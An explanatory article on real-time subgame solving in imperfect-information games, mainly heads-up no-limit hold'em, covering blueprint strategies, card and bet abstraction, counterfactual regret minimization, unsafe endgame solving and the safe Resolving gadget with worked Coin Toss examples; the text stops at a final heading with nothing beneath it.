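# Real-time subgame solving: refining a precomputed blueprint strategy during play

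## What are a blueprint, a subgame and exploitability?

Real-time subgame solving is a technique for programs that play large games with hidden information, such as poker. Before play, the designers compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. During play, the program computes a finer strategy for the part of the game it has reached, called the subgame, and uses it in place of the blueprint. Researchers judge the result by its exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win against it. They developed the technique mainly on heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, and most of the examples here come from that game.

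### The game and its size

At the start of a hand the dealer puts a small blind into the pot and the opponent puts in a big blind, twice as large. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three face-up cards (the flop) come next, followed by a second round of betting. A fourth card (the turn) and a fifth (the river) are each followed by another round. A player who has to act may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet (or check, if there is nothing to match), or raise. In the no-limit game a raise can be any whole number of chips from a minimum up to all the player has. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the best five-card hand wins. Researchers use the version from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which the big blind is 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000. Whatever one player wins the other loses,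 so the game is zero-sum.

A player's decision points are all the combinations of private cards, face-up cards and betting history at which that player may have to act. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, calculated their exact number, which rounds to 6.37 × 10^161. No computer could go through that many one by one. But the legal bets in a round depend only on the chips left, the bet to match and whether a check is possible, so he counted the betting sequences that lead to each such configuration and multiplied by the number of card combinations.

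That number is so large largely because the big blind is divided into 100 chips. The competition's 2009 game had the same depth, 200 big blinds per player, but its big blind was only 2 chips, and the count was 1.39 × 10^48. The later game is not 10^113 times harder to play well. Most of the extra situations differ from one another by a chip or two in some bet, so it makes sense to leave most bet sizes out.

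Limit hold'em has the same cards and rounds, but the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits, and papers cite both figures.

### What a strategy has to cover

Suppose a player holds the ace and king of hearts on the flop. The opponent may hold any of 1,081 hands from the remaining cards, and the player cannot tell these situations apart. They form one information set, so the player has to act the same way in all of them. The public state is what an onlooker knows from the bets and the face-up cards alone. On the flop, each public state leaves 1,176 possible hands for either player, so it contains 1,176 information sets for each player.

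A strategy gives a probability to every legal action at every information set. Poker requires a mixed strategy, which leaves some choices to chance. If a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent will fold to every bet, so some bets must be bluffs, and the bluffs must be hard to predict.

Anyone who knows a player's strategy can work out that player's range, which is the probability of each private hand given the actions so far. All 1,326 two-card hands start out equally likely, apart from those that the visible cards rule out. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the strategy takes that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a strategy always raises with a pair of aces and raises one time in four with a pair of fives, a raise quadruples the probability of aces relative to fives.

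### Equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected result is the same in every equilibrium, and this result is called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average, whatever the opponent does. In hold'em the two players take turns as dealer, so the value over a pair of hands is zero and an equilibrium player cannot lose in the long run.

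Exploitability measures the distance from this ideal. If σ* is an equilibrium, σ_i is player i's strategy, and BR(σ_i) is the best possible reply to it, then

$$\mathrm{exp}(\sigma_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i)),$$

where u_i is player i's expected winnings. Poker researchers state it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, mbb/h. Two reference points come from Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/h from an opponent. A player who folds every hand loses 750, because the cost alternates between a big blind (1,000) and a small blind (500).

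A strategy's exploitability can differ greatly from its results against particular opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each gesture at random with equal probability. Someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against that strategy, just as an equilibrium player would, but loses every round once an opponent notices and switches to paper.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

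Most strategies in this field come from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of algorithms that learn by playing against themselves. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by taking it, with everyone else's choices held fixed. CFR's core rule, regret matching, picks each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, leaving out actions whose total is negative.

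*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example in which two people play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. The learner plays rock, the opponent plays paper, and the learner loses $1. Paper would have earned $0 and scissors would have earned $1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, and the learner plays them next with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the learner then plays scissors and the opponent plays rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the totals to 1, 3 and 2, so the probabilities for the next game are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

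Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended this in 2007 to games with many successive decisions. Their algorithm runs regret matching separately at every information set:

1. Both players start with a strategy that gives every action the same probability.
2. For every information set, the algorithm computes what each action would earn if the player had played to reach that point and both players then followed their current strategies. This is the action's counterfactual value.
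3. It subtracts the value of the current mix of actions, weights the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to this information set, and adds the result to the action's total regret.
4. It resets the probabilities by regret matching and goes back to step 2.

After many rounds it returns each player's average strategy. Written out, with R⁺(I, a) for the regret of action a at information set I, or zero if that regret is negative, the rule in step 4 is

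$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{R^{T,+}(I,a)}{\sum_{b} R^{T,+}(I,b)},$$

and all actions get equal probability if no regret is positive.

The weight in step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a spot, so the strategy keeps improving even in spots it currently avoids. The average over all rounds also matters, because the strategy can change sharply from one round to the next.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the sum of the regrets at the separate information sets bounds a player's regret over the whole game. After T rounds the average regret is at most Δ·|I|·√|A|/√T, where Δ is the spread between the best and worst payoff, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. Under this bound, a tenfold gain in accuracy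 takes a hundred times as many rounds. The algorithms usually converge faster than this in practice, and *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) reports that the same is true of newer variants.

### The poker game small enough to solve

Limit hold'em is small enough to run CFR on the whole game with the available machines. Bowling, Burch and colleagues did this in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended account of a result they first published in 2015. They used a variant called CFR+, which never lets a total regret drop below zero, so an action that has done badly is used again as soon as it starts to do well. A cluster of 200 computers made 1,579 passes over the full game in 68.5 days, about 900 years of work for a single processor core, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk.

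The resulting program, Cepheus, is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because even a perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not show with 95% confidence that Cepheus is beatable. Over that many hands, luck would still affect the results too much.

Earlier programs could also be tested both by measuring their exploitability and by playing them against Cepheus, a near-perfect player. Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008, was exploitable for 235 mbb/h but lost only about 22 mbb/h to Cepheus. Hyperborean, a 2009 program, was exploitable for 441 mbb/h but lost only 19. The losses to Cepheus were smaller because an equilibrium strategy profits from an opponent's mistakes without targeting them. To win the full amount, a player has to target the program's particular weaknesses.

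CFR has improved since then. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced variants that do better than CFR+ in games where some actions are very bad mistakes, and one of them beat CFR+ in every game tested. Even with these improvements, the full no-limit game is far too large to solve. Johanson calculated that standard CFR would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory for it, and a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

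### How designers make a blueprint

They therefore solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, and use its solution in the real one. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses "blueprint" for the solution of an abstraction, and more loosely for any approximate solution of a whole game.

Designers simplify the betting by allowing only a few bet sizes, usually simple fractions or multiples of the pot. They simplify the cards by sorting similar hands into buckets and giving each bucket a single strategy. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the blueprint of Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in 2017. The blueprint kept every hand distinct in the first two betting rounds. It sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets on the turn, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million on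 the river.

Grouping similar hands requires a measure of similarity, and average strength is a poor one. A middling pair and four cards to a flush may win equally often, but the pair stays middling while the flush draw ends up either very strong or nearly worthless. The leading methods therefore compare whole distributions of future strength. They use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one hand's distribution into another's. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then forms the groups. *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games* refined this by accounting for how strength may develop over all the remaining rounds instead of only at the end.

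Next the designers run CFR on the small game. Libratus used a sampling version. In each simulated hand, one player tries every action and updates the regrets, while the opponent chooses moves at random according to the current strategy. The players then swap roles. Most of the tree goes unvisited in any one hand, so each hand takes little computation. Brown and Sandholm also usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times as fast.

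During a match, the program finds the bucket that contains its cards, matches the real betting to the most similar sequence in the small game, and chooses an action using the probabilities stored there. If the opponent bets 101 chips and the blueprint includes only a 100-chip bet, the simplest approach is to treat the bet as 100.

Moravčík and colleagues estimate that all this reduces about 10^160 situations to on the order of 10^14. That is roughly the size of limit hold'em, the largest poker game anyone had solved.

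### How far a blueprint falls short

For years nobody could measure how exploitable compressing the game made a no-limit strategy, because the best response to such a strategy was too large to compute. Competition results didn't reveal the problem either. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 24 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to compute a lower bound on a strategy's exploitability.

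Their method, local best response, plays hands against a program whose action probabilities it can look up. It tracks the program's exact range by Bayes' rule. For each bet it considers, it works out how often the program would fold at once and, if the program stays in, how often its own hand would win if nobody bet again. It then takes the action with the highest expected gain. The method is crude because it looks only one move ahead, but it is a legal way to play poker, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

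| Program | Won by local best response when it may only fold or call (mbb/h) | Won in its most effective setting (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards (no card buckets, four actions, shorter stacks) | −424 | 2,403 |
| Folding every hand | 250 | 750 |

Moravčík and colleagues' statement that programs built by abstraction are "beatable by over 3,000 mbb/g" (their mbb/g is the same unit as mbb/h) refers to the four competition programs at the top of the table. Each would lose at most a quarter as much against its worst opponent if it folded every hand. Local best response usually won the most when it only checked and called until the turn. When it could bet from the start, it bet too early and won far less, because it looks only one move ahead.

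Most of the loss comes from the card buckets. Against Hyperborean 2014, local best response did as well using only the bet sizes in that program's blueprint as it did using many more, so the program lost heavily even when it never had to interpret an unfamiliar bet. Keeping every hand distinct shifts the problem to bet sizes. Full Cards did this, which left memory for only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. It was exploitable for just 90 mbb/h by an opponent limited to those actions, but for at least 2,403 mbb/h by one that could bet other sizes.

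These scores do not forecast match results, because an opponent at the table cannot look up a program's probabilities and has to infer them from play. A low score also does not prove that a strategy is sound. Within those four actions, local best response lost 536 mbb/h to Full Cards, though a true best reply would have won 90. The large positive scores do not have that weakness, and they led Lisý and Bowling to conclude that closely approximating equilibrium in the full game would take a "substantial paradigm shift".

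### What counts as a subgame

In textbook game theory, a subgame starts from a single position that the player to move can identify with certainty, and it includes everything that can follow. If it contains one situation from an information set, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, it must contain the whole set. Every chess position starts a subgame, but in hold'em the only textbook subgame is the entire hand, because neither player knows the other's cards after the deal.

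Poker researchers therefore drop the requirement of a single starting position and keep the others. Brown and Sandholm define a subgame as a set of situations that, for each situation in it, also includes everything that can follow and every situation that either player might confuse with it. In poker, a subgame is the rest of the hand from a public state on, with every pair of private hands that the face-up cards allow. Once the river card is out, one player may hold any of 1,081 hands and the other any of 990 made from the remaining cards, so a river subgame has 1,070,190 possible starting positions. The definition doesn't determine how likely each position is. That depends on the two players' ranges, and so on how both would have played every other hand up to that point.

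## Why can a subgame with hidden information not be solved on its own?

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a program can search for the best move using only the current position and the moves that can follow it. If such a game is small enough, a solver can work backwards from the final positions, one move at a time, to find the result of every position. Brown and Sandholm note that researchers solved the entire game of checkers by splitting it into smaller, independent subgames.

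Hidden information removes that independence. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues ruled out divide-and-conquer methods such as alpha-beta, the standard search algorithm of chess programs, because the positions in a poker game depend on one another. The best action in an information set depends on how likely each situation in it is, which depends on earlier play. Less obviously, the best strategy in a subgame also depends on what the opponent could have won elsewhere in the game.

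### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm show this with a very small game. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which brings in 50 cents if it shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails. The alternative is Play, after which Player 2 has to guess how the coin landed. A right guess wins a dollar from Player 1 and a wrong guess loses one. Player 2 may also forfeit, which always costs a dollar and is never a good idea. Player 1's winnings, in dollars, are:

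| Coin | Sell | Play, Player 2 guesses Heads | Play, Player 2 guesses Tails | Play, Player 2 forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.50 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The subgame after Play contains two positions that Player 2 cannot tell apart. If Player 2 guesses Heads with probability q and Tails otherwise, Play gives Player 1 an average of 1 − 2q with a heads coin and 2q − 1 with a tails coin. At q = 1/4 these averages are +0.50 and −0.50, the same as Player 1 gets by selling. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by playing either coin, and the average result of the whole game is zero. Player 2 cannot push that average any lower, because Player 1 can always sell.

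Player 1 can exploit any other value of q. If q is above 1/4, Player 1 sells heads coins and plays tails coins, and if q is below 1/4, Player 1 does the reverse. Either way, Player 1 wins an average of |q − 1/4| dollars a game. Always guessing Heads therefore costs Player 2 an average of 75 cents a game, and always guessing Tails costs 25 cents. Guessing each side half the time also costs 25 cents, although it looks like the natural choice in the Play subgame alone, where heads and tails are symmetric.

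Now suppose Player 1 gains 50 cents by selling with tails and loses 50 cents by selling with heads. Player 2's best strategy becomes guessing Heads with probability 3/4 and Tails with probability 1/4. The Play subgame has the same positions, moves and payoffs as before, but Player 2 would lose an average of 50 cents a game by keeping the old strategy.

By the time Player 2 guesses, Player 1 has already declined to sell, so the sale price can no longer change what either player wins. The price still matters because Player 2's guessing strategy determines which coins Player 1 wants to play rather than sell.

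### Unsafe solving

Real programs start from a blueprint, and Brown and Sandholm give Coin Toss a deliberately poor one. In it, Player 1 plays 3/4 of heads coins and 1/2 of tails coins and sells the rest. When Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Player 1 therefore earns nothing on average by playing a heads coin and 50 cents by playing a tails coin. Player 1's best reply is to sell heads and play tails, which earns 50 cents with either coin, so the blueprint's exploitability is 50 cents.

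The most intuitive way to improve Player 2's part is to assume that both players followed the blueprint up to this point, work out how likely each position is, and solve the subgame from there:

1. Player 1 reaches the subgame with a heads coin with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and with a tails coin with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after Play is (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/4) = 0.6.
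3. The solver replaces everything before the subgame with a random draw that gives heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4.
4. In this new game, guessing Heads wins Player 2 an average of 20 cents, guessing Tails loses 20 cents and forfeiting loses a dollar. Player 2 therefore always guesses Heads.

Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving, because the resulting strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint. In this game, Player 1 can sell every heads coin for 50 cents and win a dollar with every tails coin, which raises Player 1's best average from 50 to 75 cents. The table gives Player 2's average result per game, in dollars, for the strategies discussed so far.

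| Player 2's strategy after Play | If Player 1 follows the blueprint | If Player 1 replies as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | −0.0625 | −0.50 |
| Always Heads (unsafe solving) | +0.1875 | −0.75 |
| Heads 1/4, Tails 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

With unsafe solving, Player 2 gains 25 cents a game if the belief of 0.6 is right. But if Player 1 plays only tails coins, the belief is wrong and Player 2 loses 25 cents more than before. Player 2 can't tell these cases apart, because in both it sees only that Player 1 chose Play. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, attribute the problem to the assumption that the opponent followed one fixed strategy before the subgame. Safe methods drop this assumption and let the opponent choose, inside the subgame, which hands to bring into it.

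### Correct beliefs are not enough

Solving the subgame on its own can fail even when the blueprint is perfect. Suppose Player 1's blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, which in Coin Toss means playing heads and tails coins equally often. The belief after Play is then 1/2, and every guess earns Player 2 an average of zero in the isolated subgame. The solver may therefore return the right mix, an even split or "always Heads". In the full game, these cost Player 2 nothing, 25 cents and 75 cents respectively if Player 1 best-responds.

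A belief above 1/2 makes "always Heads" the only solution of the subgame, and a belief below 1/2 makes "always Tails" the only solution. At exactly 1/2, every guess is a solution. No belief makes the mix of 1/4 and 3/4 the only solution, because that mix depends on the value of selling, which is not part of the subgame.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) proved in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that this can happen even in a game with a unique equilibrium and only one subgame. Their example is rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 secretly chooses first. Every reply by Player 2 to Player 1's equilibrium strategy breaks even, so a solver may return "always rock" as a valid solution. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses the same example to show that re-solving a single subgame can produce a highly exploitable strategy, even when the beliefs come from an optimal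 strategy.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a variant with unequal payoffs. The opponent secretly chooses Heads or Tails, and then Player 1 chooses. Player 1 wins 1 if both chose Heads, 2 if both chose Tails, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses Heads two-thirds of the time, and Player 1 wins 2/3 on average. If the solver assumes the opponent plays this way, always choosing Tails also averages 2/3, so the solver may return that strategy. Player 1 then wins nothing if the opponent switches to always choosing Heads.

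In all these games the opponent has no moves left inside the subgame, so nothing there penalizes the solver for choosing a predictable strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm also describe a case where solving a subgame on its own is sound. Player 1 openly chooses one of many games, and the two players then play that game from its beginning. No hidden information predates the subgame, so the players can solve the chosen game alone and never need to solve the others.

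Their second proposition covers the games between these two cases. Suppose that every strategy exploitable for more than ε in the full game is also exploitable for more than δ within the subgame. Then solving the subgame to within δ gives a strategy within ε of equilibrium in the full game. In the openly chosen games ε can be as small as δ, but in rock-paper-scissors it is 1, the whole stake, however accurate the solver is. They call the proposition "admittedly somewhat trivial", and it provides no way to find ε for a game as large as poker. It does explain why unsafe solving might work in poker. An opponent who still has several bets to make can punish many bad strategies inside the subgame, so the solver has to avoid them.

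### Poker programs that solved the end of the hand

Poker researchers used unsafe solving for years before anyone analysed it. The 2003 limit hold'em programs of Billings and colleagues already contained the main idea, though they did all the computation before play. For one program, PsOpti2, the team solved a simplified game covering the first three betting rounds and derived from it the players' ranges after each of seven ways the first round could go. They then used those ranges to solve the later rounds separately. They knew that the ranges were only estimates. Finding the exact ranges would normally require solving the whole game, which would make splitting it unnecessary. Another program, PsOpti1, ignored the first round of betting and treated all hands as equally likely, which the team called technically wrong but "surprisingly effective".

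GS1, which Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University in 2006, was the first poker program to solve subgames during play. It also played limit hold'em. Before play, it computed strategies for only the first two rounds, on the unrealistic assumption that nobody would bet afterwards. When the third round began, it updated the probability of each hand by Bayes' rule and solved the last two rounds as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly. According to a news item from that July, *Computer poker program sets its own Texas Hold'em strategy* (2006), GS1 outperformed the two leading commercial programs in tests at the university. But Gilpin and Sandholm later reported no statistically significant difference between GS1 and its rivals, Sparbot and Vexbot.

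*Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) describes its successor, GS2. The advance computation now covered three rounds, with 15, 225 and 900 buckets, and took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory. GS2 discarded the precomputed third-round strategy, partly because that strategy relied on a rough guess about fourth-round betting. Once the turn card was dealt, the program computed a new solution for the last two rounds, usually in under a minute. This solution had only 10 buckets for the third round and 100 for the fourth, but they had to cover only the hands possible with the four face-up cards, whereas the 900 precomputed buckets had to cover every possible set of four.

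GS2 beat GS1 by about 31 mbb/h over 50,000 hands and roughly tied with Sparbot and Vexbot. These results are little evidence of how much solving during play helps, because GS1 did that too. Gilpin and Sandholm tested two of their new techniques separately (a better way of forming buckets and a better estimate of fourth-round betting), and both helped, but they did not run a version of GS2 without real-time solving.

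In the same year, Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen wrote in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* that solving a hand in two phases causes "important strategic errors", in part because the second phase starts from inaccurate beliefs. Their new program, GS3, computed one strategy for all four rounds in advance. It beat GS2 by 222 mbb/h, with a 95% confidence interval from 151 to 293. GS3 also had far more buckets and a better way of forming them, so the margin can't be attributed only to dropping the split. A better blueprint would have addressed the problem of inaccurate beliefs, but the rock-paper-scissors proof, eight years later, showed that solving a subgame on its own can fail even when the beliefs are exact.

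### Endgame solving in no-limit hold'em

Ganzfried and Sandholm brought the method back in 2015 for no-limit hold'em, where no competitive program had used it before. Their program followed its blueprint through the first three rounds and solved the river, the last round, during play:

1. It looked up how likely the blueprint was to play each of the 1,081 possible hands in the way the player had. It did this separately for each player, multiplied the results for every pair of hands, and set pairs that share a card to zero. Earlier programs had skipped this last correction and treated the two hands as independent.
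2. For each hand it computed the chance of winning against the other player's range, and sorted the hands into buckets by that chance. Blueprints usually sort hands by how they do against a random hand, which is a poor guide to an opponent who has just called several large bets.
3. It solved the resulting game exactly as a linear program, using the real size of the pot even if the blueprint had misread an earlier bet.

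In the worked example, the program holds an eight and a ten that have not improved. An opponent following the blueprint would never have played a worse hand this way, so the program's chance of winning a showdown is calculated as zero. That figure depends entirely on the opponent having played as the blueprint would. The solution checks 74% of the time and bluffs the other 26%, betting two-thirds of the pot, the full pot or twice the pot. The whole process took about eight seconds.

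They tested the program with and without endgame solving against the two strongest entrants of the 2013 computer poker competition. In hands where both versions reached the river, endgame solving improved the result by 87 ± 50 mbb/h against Hyperborean and by 29 ± 25 mbb/h against Slumbot (95% confidence intervals). Only about a third of the hands reached the river, so the gain over a whole match was smaller. Neither opponent searched for weaknesses in the new river strategy, so the gains do not show how exploitable it was.

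Ganzfried and Sandholm acknowledged that endgame solving has no general guarantee and can produce highly exploitable strategies, but they left open whether it might always be harmless in poker. Brown and Sandholm later measured the exploitability of the strategies it produces in smaller versions of hold'em. It was usually far below the blueprint's, but in one case it was more than nine times as high.

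## What makes a re-solved subgame safe?

Unsafe solving fails because it relies on a guess about the opponent's earlier play. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gave the first method that needs no such guess and has a guarantee about the whole game. For each hand the opponent might bring into the subgame, the program computes the most the opponent could win from there against the blueprint. If the new strategy lets the opponent win no more than that with any hand, the opponent has no new reason to enter the subgame.

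In rock-paper-scissors, this condition rules out "always rock", which an unsafe solver may return. Each of the opponent's three secret choices is worth 0 to the opponent against the equilibrium mix, so the limit for each is 0. Paper is worth 1 against "always rock", which exceeds that limit.

### The Resolving gadget

The solver now needs a game whose solutions respect the limit for every hand. Burch and colleagues build one by adding an opening to the subgame, which makes it a gadget game. Theirs goes by the name Resolving:

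1. For every hand the opponent could hold, the program computes the value of the opponent's best reply to the blueprint, assuming the opponent has played to reach the subgame with that hand. This value becomes the hand's fixed payoff.
2. The gadget game opens with a chance move that deals a hand to each player. The probability of each pair is proportional to the chance of the deal times the probability that the program would have played its own hand this way. The opponent's past choices do not enter into it.
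3. The opponent looks at its hand and either terminates, which ends the game and pays the fixed payoff, or follows, which leads into the subgame.
4. After a follow, the subgame goes on with its usual moves and payoffs.
5. The program solves this game for both sides, plays its own half of the solution in the real hand and discards the opponent's half.

The program can rely on the weights in step 2 because it knows its own strategy. It does not know the opponent's strategy, so in step 3 it lets the opponent in effect pick a range by following with some hands and terminating with others. The program's solution has to hold up against whichever range is worst for the program.

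In symbols, let the opponent be player 2, let r be a situation at the start of the subgame, and let π₋₂(r) be the probability of r counting only the moves of chance and the program. The opening deals r with probability π₋₂(r)/k, where k is the sum of π₋₂ over all starting situations. The solver multiplies the subgame's payoffs by k to cancel that division. The payoff for terminating in information set I is

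$$\tilde u_2(I\cdot T)=\frac{k\,v_2(I)}{\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-2}(h)},$$

where v₂(I) is the opponent's counterfactual value for I when it replies perfectly to the blueprint. Counterfactual values already include the probability of reaching I, so the formula divides it out.

In Coin Toss, Player 2 guesses whether a coin that only Player 1 has seen shows heads or tails. Under the poor blueprint described earlier, playing a heads coin is worth 0 to Player 1 and playing a tails coin is worth 50 cents, so these are the fixed payoffs for terminating. The gadget deals heads and tails equally often, instead of using the 0.6 belief from Player 1's blueprint that misled the unsafe solver. If Player 2 always guesses Heads, Player 1 terminates with a heads coin for nothing and follows with a tails coin for a dollar, averaging 50 cents. Player 1 averages only 25 cents if Player 2 keeps to the blueprint,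 so always guessing Heads is no longer a solution.

Leave out forfeiting, and let q be the probability that Player 2 guesses Heads. Following is worth 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails, so Player 2 has to satisfy

$$1-2q\le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2q-1\le \tfrac12 ,$$

which gives 1/2 ≤ q ≤ 3/4. Any such guess solves the gadget game. In the full game, Player 1's best reply is to sell heads coins for 50 cents and play tails coins for 2q − 1, which averages q − 1/4. That leaves Player 1 with between 25 and 50 cents, and the blueprint left 50.

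### Why the opponent cannot gain

The proof first looks at the gadget game alone, and then at the rest of the game.

1. The opponent can terminate with every hand, so it gets at least the fixed payoffs.
2. The program can play the blueprint in the subgame. Following then earns the opponent no more than the fixed payoff with any hand, because that payoff already assumes a perfect reply to the blueprint. The program can therefore hold the opponent to the fixed payoffs, and the value of the gadget game is exactly their average.
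3. The program's half of an equilibrium must achieve that value. If one hand earned more by following, the opponent could follow with it, terminate with all the others and beat the value. So with every hand, the subgame is worth no more to the opponent than it was against the blueprint.
4. In the full game, a perfect opponent can work out its reply from the end of the game back to the start, choosing the most valuable action at each decision. The program has changed nothing outside the subgame, so options that never lead there keep their old values. Options that do lead there are worth the same or less. The best option at the last decision before the subgame is therefore worth no more than before, and the same holds at each earlier decision, back to the first.

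Write σ for the blueprint, σ′ for the blueprint with a new strategy in subgame S, and CBV(I) for the value of the opponent's best reply from information set I on. The theorem behind step 4 is

$$\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma'}(I)\le \mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma}(I)\ \text{ for every } I \text{ at the start of } S\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{exp}(\sigma')\le \mathrm{exp}(\sigma).$$

A program re-solves only the subgames it reaches, but an opponent who knows the method can work out what it would do in any subgame. Brown and Sandholm point out that re-solving whichever subgame comes up is therefore equivalent to re-solving all of them independently. Resolving is still safe in this case. A subgame's fixed payoffs depend on the blueprint inside it and on the program's earlier play, and re-solving another subgame changes neither, so the theorem applies to each subgame in turn.

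The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Coin Toss, Player 2's best strategy is to guess Heads with probability 1/4. This violates the condition because playing a heads coin would then be worth 50 cents instead of nothing. The increase is harmless because Player 1 can already get 50 cents by selling the coin, but the gadget contains no information about selling. Using this slack, which researchers call a gift, takes a further step.

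### Storing values instead of strategies

Burch and colleagues wanted to use re-solving to save memory as well as to improve a blueprint. A program can store its strategy for the early part of the game, which they call the trunk, and one value per hand at the start of each subgame. It can then delete the subgame strategies and rebuild them when needed.

This works because the values provide information that the subgame lacks on its own. Suppose Player 2 already had the best strategy in Coin Toss. The fixed payoffs would be +0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, and the two conditions would become 1 − 2q ≤ 0.50 and 2q − 1 ≤ −0.50, which only q = 1/4 satisfies. No belief about the coin would be enough to determine that mix.

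Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, exploitable for less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chips per hand, and discarded its strategy for the second round. When they rebuilt that strategy with Resolving, exploitability fell toward zero at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of iterations. With unsafe solving, it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand. Resolving took about 0.1% more time than unsafe solving.

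Their algorithm CFR-D (the D is for decomposition) applies the same idea while solving the game, so that the full strategy never has to exist anywhere. Each round goes as follows:

1. Both players' trunk strategies come from regret matching, as in ordinary CFR.
2. The algorithm takes one subgame at a time and solves it for the ranges that the trunk strategies currently produce.
3. It records the value of each hand at the start of that subgame, adds it to a running average and deletes the solution.
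4. It updates the regrets in the trunk with those values.

It ends with an average trunk strategy and the average values, both of which Resolving needs during play. The subgame solutions in step 2 must be good even for hands that a player would currently never bring into the subgame, because updating the trunk strategy requires the value of bringing them there. CFR produces such solutions without extra work, but a linear program's solution may need to be corrected afterwards.

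If each subgame solution is accurate to within ε_S, a player's average regret after T rounds is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_{TR}|\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}+N_S\,\varepsilon_S ,$$

where Δ is the spread of payoffs, |𝓘_TR| is the number of information sets in the trunk, A is the largest number of actions and N_S is the number of information sets at the start of a subgame. More rounds shrink only the first term, so sloppy subgame solutions put a floor under the error.

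Splitting a game with S states halfway reduces the memory needed from the order of S to the order of √S. Burch and colleagues calculated that CFR-D could solve limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, while a complete strategy would fill more than 200 terabytes. But CFR-D has to solve every subgame again in each trunk round, so the work grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², and a tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten thousand times the work instead of a hundred. Burch and colleagues judged this too slow for limit hold'em, which was later solved with CFR+.

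Burch and colleagues also tried using Resolving to improve a weak blueprint. They made one for Leduc hold'em in which players could not distinguish some of the cards. For example, a player with a jack could not tell whether the face-up card was a queen or a king. That blueprint was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Resolving with all the cards distinct lowered this to 0.33 within 200 iterations, and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000. Unsafe solving ended at 0.39, although it won about 0.004 chips per hand more than Resolving against the blueprint itself. The closeness of 0.39 to the starting figure is a coincidence, and they report that in other situations the unsafe strategy can be less exploitable, or significantly more exploitable.

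### The Maxmargin gadget

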